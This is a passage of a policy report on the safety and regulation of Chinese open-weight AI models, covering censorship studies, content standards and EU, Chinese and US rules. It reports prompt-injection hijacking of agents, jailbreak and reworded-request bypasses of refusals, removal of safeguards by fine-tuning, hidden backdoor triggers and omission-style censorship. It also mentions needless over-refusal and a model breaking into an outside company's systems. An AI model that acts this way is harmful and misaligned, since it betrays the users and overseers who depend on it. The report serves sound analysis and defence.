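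A national standard turns these duties into engineering targets. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. It lists 31 safety risks and treats 29 of them as "illegal and unhealthy" information. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes an earlier draft that sorted 31 risks into five categories.

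| Stage | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Choosing data | Sample every source, and reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtering data | Remove such content from all training data with keywords, classifiers or manual checks |
| Writing safety examples | Have at least one reviewer approve each example; the set should cover all 31 risks |
| Testing replies | At least 90% of sampled replies must contain none of the 31 risks |
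| Refusing | Refuse obviously extreme questions and clear attempts to elicit illegal content; answer everything else |
| Checking for hidden behaviour | Inspect the model regularly for backdoors and deal with any that turn up |

The 90% target matters most for open weights because it applies to the model's output before any further processing. To meet it, a company whose model breaks the rules has to change the model itself rather than add a filter, and that change remains in the weights it publishes.

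The tests also cover refusals. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In a sample of 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit prevents a model that refuses everything from passing, but it covers only the kinds of questions in the set.

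Much of the standard would look familiar to a Western developer, including its rules on privacy, copyright, factual accuracy and software security. The distinctly political rules ban subversion, separatism and harm to the nation's image. Some clauses could serve both ordinary safety and political control. A rule against endangering national security covers requests for help attacking a power grid, which developers everywhere want their models to refuse, but an official could also apply it to criticism of the army. Even under the accuracy clause, replies should fit "mainstream perception" as well as scientific knowledge.

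The standard is written for companies that serve the public and doesn't set duties for a foreign hospital running a downloaded model. The Georgetown University centre that translated it doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

### The same request about two countries

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were worse than refusals. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, one Chinese model described a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

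The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so Pan and Xu conclude that weaker technology or different customers cannot fully explain it. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but the evidence is a single model, and Pan and Xu say their comparison does not establish a cause.

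A later paper, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), isolates the political element better. It uses 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, each in three versions that differ only in the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the share of requests that models explicitly refused in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
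|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Doubao | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

A generally cautious model would refuse all three versions about equally, so the Chinese models were reacting specifically to China, as were the American ones to a much smaller degree. Liu and colleagues don't establish why. An American model might refuse because the user could be arrested for organising a petition, or because it learned from its training data that such requests are sensitive.

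The Chinese models also refused requests for help mobilising people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 53.7% of mobilisation requests that supported the government and 65.7% of those that opposed it, compared with 23.6% and 41.7% for opinion requests. They therefore refused to help with campaigns for the government more often than they refused to write criticism of it. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors similarly tolerated some harsh criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

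Still, refusing two-fifths of plain criticism goes well beyond a ban on organising. The models could distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four Chinese models labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Doubao refused to classify some items. One likely reason for the extra refusals is the same trade-off that makes models refuse harmless questions about malware. A company that fears punishment for a forbidden answer but expects little for a needless refusal will train its model to refuse even when the risk is low.

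Political refusals are at least as easy to bypass as other refusals. An automated search that reworded requests, with up to 64 attempts per request, got Chinese models to comply with 74.5% of the political requests they had first refused in English. These requests came from a separate set about authoritarian abuses such as rigging elections.

A model that is strict about Chinese politics isn't necessarily strict about weapons or biology. Kimi K2.6 had the second-lowest score of nine models on the harmful requests in FORTRESS, and CAISI found Chinese models more likely to answer sensitive biology questions than American models with guardrails on. These tests differ too much from the political ones to compare rates directly.

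### What changes with the language

CAISI measures political content by how often a model agrees with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In its evaluation published in December 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese figure was about the same as for DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. An English-speaking customer who tried K2 Thinking briefly could easily have missed the higher rate in Chinese.

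Liu and colleagues found a seemingly opposite pattern. The extra refusals for requests about China amounted to 62 percentage points in English, but were 42 points lower in Chinese. This is partly because the models more often avoided requests in Chinese without refusing them, for example by sending the user to official channels. Such replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help narrows the difference between the languages but does not remove it. The two projects also measured different things, since a model can agree with an official position when answering a question and still help someone organise a petition.

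Omissions are harder to count than refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek seldom refused but often left sensitive material out of its final answer after including it in its reasoning. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. The models tended either to refuse or to omit information, and rarely did both. A test that counts only refusals would therefore miss the censorship in some heavily censored models.

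### Political slant in American and European models

American developers mostly write their own content policies. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its rules for harmful requests, and Anthropic publishes a specification of how its models should behave. Their safety tests focus on harms such as weapons, hacking and self-harm. Mistral, the main French developer, writes rules for its guard model that cover similar categories, such as violence and kidnapping.

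*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models by having them describe 3,991 politically prominent people and rating how positive each description was. The ratings varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the question. American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values. Noels and colleagues found some censorship in every group, mostly suited to the provider's home audience.

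The Chinese restrictions differ from the slant of American models because a regulator requires them and can punish a company for leaving them out. A user who dislikes one American model's slant can often find another with different leanings, but Chinese developers have much less freedom to differ on subjects the law covers.

American models can also reflect Chinese state influence. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study published in Nature, found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports this pattern for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. No Chinese regulator oversees those models, but they can pick up official views because state media makes up part of the Chinese text available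 for training.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of English replies and 12% of Chinese ones, while American models did so in 2 to 3%. CAISI's headline finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such claims as American models therefore describes V3.1's Chinese answers better than its English ones. These percentages can't be compared with K2 Thinking's 26%, because CAISI expanded its question set between the two evaluations.

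### Agents that obey an attacker's instructions

The same CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, also covered agent hijacking, CAISI's term for prompt injection aimed at an AI agent. For example, a hospital's AI assistant might open a message from a supplier that contains instructions to send staff passwords to an outside address.

CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

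The hijacking ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. It could mean that the American models failed in 2% of cases and R1-0528 in 24%, or that they failed in 8% and it failed in 96%. CAISI's results also call for some caution because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the results by declaring that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests may still be sound, and CAISI has since published results that reflect well on a Chinese developer.

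No public hijacking attack succeeded against Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in CAISI's July 2026 tests. CAISI first used a separate set of cases to find the best public attack for each model and task, which makes the result more convincing than a test with one fixed attack. GLM-5.2 also withstood CAISI's automated search for new attacks better than other open models did, but that search covered only one malicious task and one route.

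Weakness against hijacking is therefore not a fixed feature of Chinese models. No content law requires it, and developers can reduce it with better training. This weakness matters far more to the hospital than what the model will say about Taiwan, though a newspaper or a school might reasonably care more about the model's answers on Taiwan.

### Censorship, foreign servers and planted behaviour

People debating Chinese models often merge political censorship with two other concerns, that a foreign company will see the user's data and that someone has planted hidden behaviour in the model. Running the model locally affects each of the three differently.

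| Concern | What running the model locally changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Political censorship | Removes the developer's own filters | Refusals, omissions and slant in the weights |
| Data sent to a foreign service | Keeps prompts and replies off the developer's servers | Leaks through the deployer's own tools or a hijacked agent |
| Planted behaviour | Lets the deployer isolate the model and examine its weights | Any hidden trigger that nobody has found |

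Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. The argument is right about data, since a hospital that runs Kimi on its own computers sends nothing to Moonshot. It doesn't resolve the other two concerns, which involve the weights themselves.

Some of the censorship is clearly in the weights. TechRepublic notes that DeepSeek's political answers appeared when the model ran locally. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's restrictions persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its output. A company could therefore inherit these restrictions from a model whose name doesn't mention DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of the weights from those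 of the providers' filters in their experiment, though the China effect also appeared in the pair of small open models.

A deployer can try to remove the restrictions with further training. Refusals should be fairly easy to remove, as they are for other subjects. Restoring omitted facts may be just as easy if the model learned them in training, and DeepSeek's reasoning suggests that it often did. It would be harder if the developer had filtered a subject out of the training data, as the Chinese standard requires for illegal content, because the deployer would have to train the model on the missing facts. A general slant is even harder to remove, since it may slightly affect answers on thousands of topics.

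A planted behaviour, or backdoor, is a response that somebody has trained a model to give only when a particular trigger appears. For example, a coding model might write secure programs except when a prompt names a certain company. In agent hijacking, the attacker supplies instructions from outside and needs no access to training. Political refusals differ from both because any user can find them by asking.

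None of the political or hijacking tests described above would reliably reveal a backdoor. If the trigger were a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, and checking them all at a million a second would take about 200,000 years. Testers can improve on blind guessing by looking for unusual activity inside the model, which open weights make possible. But a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor without ruling it out. Backdoors are a concern within China too. The Chinese standard requires developers to look for them, since a Chinese developer may also build on data or software that someone else has tampered with.

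The most dependable protection is to limit what the model can do. A backdoor that makes an assistant send files abroad fails on a machine with no outside connection. A backdoor that inserts a flaw into a program could still do damage, because people will run the program on other machines. Code from any model therefore needs a separate security check.

### How much developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded each one in six areas, based on 37 indicators. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in the three areas most relevant to safety tuning and disclosure.

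| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The three American leaders disclose the most, but nationality explains only part of the ranking. One company each from the United States, China and Europe failed, and Mistral came last despite the European Union's strict AI rules. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, which include safety benchmarks and privacy. They failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review. This pattern roughly fits the priorities of their regulator, which checks what a model says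 to the public more closely than what an expert could make it do.

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its priorities shape the grades. One of the six graded areas is existential safety, meaning a company's plans for preventing AI from threatening human survival. The institute says leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address this area. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. A reader who cares mainly about hacking or privacy would weight the indicators differently and might rank the companies differently.

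The index leaves out Moonshot, Amazon and Thinking Machines, the developers of several leading open models. Parts of it are also already out of date. The reviewers faulted DeepSeek for having no published safety framework, but the company has since commissioned Concordia AI's evaluation of V4-Pro and published a summary of its policy on systemic risks.

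## European, Chinese and American rules applied to one model

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens and publishes the weights under the MIT licence. The model has 2 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. A German software company downloads it, fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of manuals and support tickets, and sells it to European hospitals as an assistant for their IT staff. The German company runs the model on rented servers in Virginia.

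| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | Full duties for a model with "systemic risk" | Content and registration rules for any public service in China; possibly an export licence for future releases | No frontier-model duties at this model's size |
| German company | Rules for the product it sells; duties for the model only if it retrains on a huge scale | None for a service offered only in Europe | No frontier-model duties |
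| American host | Data-protection duties towards its German customer | None | No frontier-model duties |

Most of these rules apply to the developer, which has little control over the model once the weights are public. The German company and the host have more control but fewer duties.

### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Its duties for these models fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

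The strictest duties are for models with systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. With 104 billion active parameters, each token costs about 6.24 × 10¹¹ operations, so the model reaches the threshold at

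10²⁵ ÷ (6.24 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

or about 16 trillion. At 30 trillion tokens, the Chinese model has used about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the threshold.

The estimate leaves out some of the computation in reinforcement learning, where the model also has to generate the text it learns from. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes the usual six. A model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens would be just under the threshold, but reinforcement learning on about 770 billion tokens that it generated itself would put it over.

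Training compute is a rough guide to a model's danger. Amazon's Ergo, with 55 billion active parameters, would need about 30 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and gpt-oss-120b, with 5.1 billion, would need more than 300 trillion. Better training methods can make a model more capable without more compute. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model has none. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it.

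### The open-source exemption and its limit

If the Chinese model were below the threshold and the Commission had not designated it, its developer would have fewer obligations. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Foreign providers of these models also don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. The developer would still need a policy for complying with European copyright law and would have to publish a summary of its training data.

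The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a form that providers can use to document their models. It asks for the model's design, size, licence and methods of distribution, among other things. Companies that sign the Code promise to keep old versions of the document for ten years after the model's release. They also promise to answer questions from companies building on the model, normally within 14 days.

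The form also has a field for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a hash (a short code computed from the model's files). The German company could use a hash to confirm that its download was the official one. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so nobody can use it to trace altered copies.

A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people use, change and redistribute it freely. The MIT licence does, but Kimi K3's probably doesn't, because large companies have to sign an agreement with Moonshot before they can sell access to the model.

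The exemption from documentation does not apply to a model with systemic risk, whatever its licence. Publishing the weights lets outsiders inspect a model, which can partly replace documentation, but it does not reduce the harm a dangerous model could do. According to the Act's preamble, ensuring compliance may also be harder after an open release.

Our Chinese developer would therefore have to test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It would also have to report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Some of these duties suit open weights better than others. Testing is at least as useful as it is for a closed model, because the developer can't withdraw the weights later. Protection against theft matters only until the release. The developer can report only the incidents it learns about, and it will hear little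 about private copies.

### What the Code adds

The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing offers less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

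The European Commission's first list of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese developer was on the list, although Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models.

The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is a serious threat to a company with European customers and offices, but much less of one to a Chinese start-up that earns its money elsewhere and gives its weights away. The Commission can also demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer could comply by deleting its own upload, but the German company would still have its copy.

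### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Changing the model does not automatically make the German company responsible for it as its provider. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

A third of this model's original training compute is about 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to fine-tune it on 10 trillion tokens. The German company used 1 billion tokens, or one part in 30,000 of the original training. This is far below the threshold, so the company takes on no duties for the model itself.

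This protects small companies from rules written for the largest developers, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, researchers tried to restore filtered-out biology knowledge by training on 305 million tokens, which would be about one part in 100,000 of the Chinese model's training. Removing refusals usually takes less training. Someone could therefore make the model much more dangerous and republish it without becoming its provider under the guidelines.

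A company that passes the threshold has duties only for what it changed, according to the Code's transparency chapter. It would document its own fine-tuning and name the original model. That limit is sensible, since the German company cannot know what was in the Chinese developer's training data.

The guidelines would treat the German company more harshly if the Chinese developer had clearly excluded the EU from its licence and the German company built the model into a European product anyway. The German company would then count as the provider of the whole model and have to assess its systemic risks, despite not having trained it. A Chinese developer could use such a clause to shift its European duties onto its users, so a company choosing an open model should check for one.

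The German company must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and stricter rules apply if its product has a high-risk use, such as in a medical device. European data-protection law covers any patient information that passes through the assistant, including on the servers in Virginia. None of these rules requires the host to check whether someone else is using the same weights to write ransomware.

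### Chinese rules for services, weights and exports

China's Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so the developer must meet the content standard and register if it runs a chatbot there. The Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service, and do not require separate approval to publish weights. They do not apply to the German company or the American host as long as both serve only Europeans.

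The content rules still affect the weights the German company downloads, but they do much less to establish whether those weights would help an attacker. DeepSeek's three tiers and Moonshot's rule about the cyber frontier address that question, but both are the companies' own policies.

Export controls could give Beijing more influence over releases. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne, the draft would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to offering foreigners access through a website or an API. Technology already public through an open-source release would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

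The draft would therefore not affect the German company's copy. It could affect the developer's next model, because those weights aren't public yet. If the technology is on the list, the developer might need a licence before uploading them, though it would be easier to get than one for a private sale. That would give China a checkpoint before release, when a government can still act. But a ministry could use export licensing to keep valuable technology at home while approving a dangerous model with little commercial value.

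### American rules in force

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models, but the Trump administration has still intervened in releases. In June 2026 it in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models, and it requested a temporary delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this a de facto licensing scheme in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*.

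The administration also runs a secretive review of new models. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the review apparently excludes open-weight models. He considers it voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or other intervention. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

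If the exclusion still stands, the Chinese model could reach American hosts without the review that an equally capable closed American model would get. CAISI could test it after release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but hosts don't have to act on the results.

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European threshold. A model with 104 billion active parameters would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese model was trained on 30 trillion, so it counts as a systemic risk under the European rules but not as a frontier model under California's.

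A larger open model would come under SB 53, which counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it. The developer would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report. If its annual revenue were above $500 million, it would also have to publish a safety framework. California could have trouble enforcing these duties against a company with no presence in the state. A host that only runs another company's model isn't its developer and doesn't have these duties.

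Derek Slater argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026) that many safety bills assume one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens to it later. Open-source developers pointed out where this assumption failed in recent California proposals and persuaded legislators to make changes. Slater worries that developers often lack the legal and technical help to do this elsewhere.

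### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals for frontier AI, and none is law. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that an earlier Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, but Hashim and colleagues note that none of the current three would override stronger state laws.

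| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could stop one | Difficulty with foreign open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | Emergency orders | An order to the developer doesn't remove copies held by others |
| MONITOR Act | Private organisations | Refuse approval for release | A foreign developer may publish without applying |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Block release | A Chinese developer is unlikely to admit American evaluators |

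The original text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, deals with open weights most clearly. Like California's law, it sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that first offered a model through an API and later published the weights would therefore have to assess it twice. DeepSeek's policy makes the same distinction, with separate approvals for a service and a download.

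The bill's definition of catastrophic risk could also limit the moving baseline that weakens developers' own comparisons. It excludes the risk from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for general models of this kind. A developer could therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's open model. But another part of the definition covers assistance with weapons only if that assistance "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's published weights make it public.

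Other parts of the bill suit closed models better. Developers must report several kinds of incident, including unauthorised modification of a model's weights. The Chinese model's MIT licence authorises modification in advance, so someone could train out its refusals without causing a reportable incident of this kind. The bill is also unclear about fine-tuning. It adds the compute used for later changes to that of the original training run, so a company that makes a small change to a very large model might count as having developed a frontier model itself. The German company would not, because its combined total is below 10²⁶, but a company that fine-tuned a bigger model might.

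A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains the emergency powers in the July version. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use by the developer. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. These powers would be useful against a developer that had announced a release date but hadn't yet uploaded the weights. After the upload, an order to the developer would not stop the copy running in Virginia.

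Trahan has since revised the bill, and it remains the least prescriptive of the three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. For open weights, approval before release makes more sense than supervision afterwards. The weakness is that a foreign developer might never apply. Congress would then have to decide whether American hubs and hosts may carry an unapproved model, because they are the only companies in the chain that American officials can easily reach.

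The SAFE AI Act is the strongest proposal and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026) describes civil penalties, incident reporting and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues add that government evaluators would test models inside the companies before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, and several generations of successors to GLM-5.2 will probably appear in that time.

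The liability rule would be hard to apply to the German company's assistant. Suppose the assistant breaks into another company's network while trying to fix a hospital's server. The Chinese developer trained the model, the German company fine-tuned it and gave it access to the network, and the American host supplied the computing power. An investigator would have to work out whether the behaviour came from the original weights, the fine-tuning or the permissions. Making the original developer pay for everything would discourage open releases without giving the German company any reason to restrict its agent. It would work better to hold each company liable for what it controlled, with the developer responsible for faults in the weights it published and the German company for its fine-tuning and the permissions it granted.

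In a point related to Hall's, Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and whether it runs in an isolated environment. The German company controls those permissions, but most frontier bills barely address companies in its position.

### Who supports restrictions and who opposes them

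In the summer of 2026, some American officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged copying of closed American ones. In July, Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions. Slater reports that Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations had signed it by September. The letter argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security. It asked for targeted measures against real risks instead of broad limits.

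Among the largest closed developers, OpenAI and Google signed days after the letter came out and Anthropic didn't, according to Masnick (2026), a critic of the proposed restrictions who writes for Techdirt. Anthropic said it opposed a ban on open weights, but Masnick argues that its preferred rules would forbid what makes such models useful. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, sees a commercial motive in the big American laboratories' warnings. The signatories have commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells chips for running open models and Microsoft earns money from hosting them.

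Some supporters of open weights want the government to help American developers catch up. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a legal safe harbour for these developers in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). Hedlin wants the government to promise companies tens of billions of dollars, payable only when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would take no stake in the companies. Hedlin also wants federal agencies to prefer secure American open models where they need to run or customise a model themselves, and wants closed developers to sell the right to train open models on their outputs.

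Government funding for safety could improve models from developers that American law can't easily compel, if those developers copied the methods. But someone would first have to invent safeguards that survive tampering. The best evidence so far that this is possible concerns filtering biology data and comes from small models, and Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill left most of it in place. A government funding this work would need to test models after fine-tuning them to defeat the safeguards. Otherwise, it could spend billions on refusals that a user can remove in an afternoon.

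MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but thinks they should face the same review as closed ones, and that the government should ban any that fail. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, for example, got into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta intends to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt version 1.2 from the tests that version 1.1 needed.

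Attackers may remove an open model's safeguards, which is a reason for the review to include a worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss. Critics commonly object that testing the safeguards is pointless because attackers will remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training another model on their outputs. But MacCarthy understates the difference, since a closed developer can cut off a customer who does this.

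Opponents also say that a ban would be unenforceable, but MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or use them on servers run by companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. This is a good argument for our 2-trillion-parameter model. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and need 13 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most users would have to rent the cards. A ban would probably end the German company's service in Virginia quickly, but it would achieve much less against a model that fits on a laptop.

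Even for the large model, a ban would most affect people who obey the law. The German company could move to a European host, and so could a criminal group. MacCarthy accepts that facilities and companies outside American jurisdiction are the real problem, but compares a ban to gun control, which can improve safety even if some criminals still get guns. The comparison holds for casual misuse, which becomes less likely as access gets harder, but is weaker for a state or an organised gang, which needs only one copy and can then duplicate it freely.

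### After the weights cross the border

Each government controls a different part of the model's supply chain. China can stop the developer from publishing its next model. The United States can order the hub to delete its copy and the host to switch off its servers. The EU can keep the assistant out of European hospitals and fine the developer, though it may not be able to collect the fine. No government can find every copy, and each would need the others' help to shut down even the services that operate legally.

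Cooperation is therefore most useful before release. MacCarthy proposed in August that American and Chinese officials use safety talks planned for September to discuss dangerous models, including open ones. The talks would cover narrow, technical subjects, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, so that the work could continue despite disputes over trade and chips. The two countries already cooperate against online scam centres and networks that share child sexual abuse material. To give China a reason to negotiate, MacCarthy would also require every model, open or closed, to undergo a safety review before entering the American market.

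Hedlin thinks an agreement on open weights would be easier to reach if the United States and China both made leading open models. Their promises would then be comparable, and China would have less reason to suspect that American proposals were meant to hold back its companies. Hedlin also suggests that the United States share safety methods with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

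Open weights would make some parts of an agreement easier to check, because each side could download the other's published models and test them without permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Checks before release are harder, because a developer has to trust a foreign government with its model. But a company that intends to publish its weights in two weeks loses little by handing them over early, whereas a closed developer would give away its main asset. Joint testing could therefore start with open models.

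The British and American institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 showed that governments can test a model together, but Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. An agreement that gave American, British and Chinese testers the model's weights would remove that limit. The testers would also need more time than Moonshot allowed, and a commitment from the developer to wait if they found something serious.
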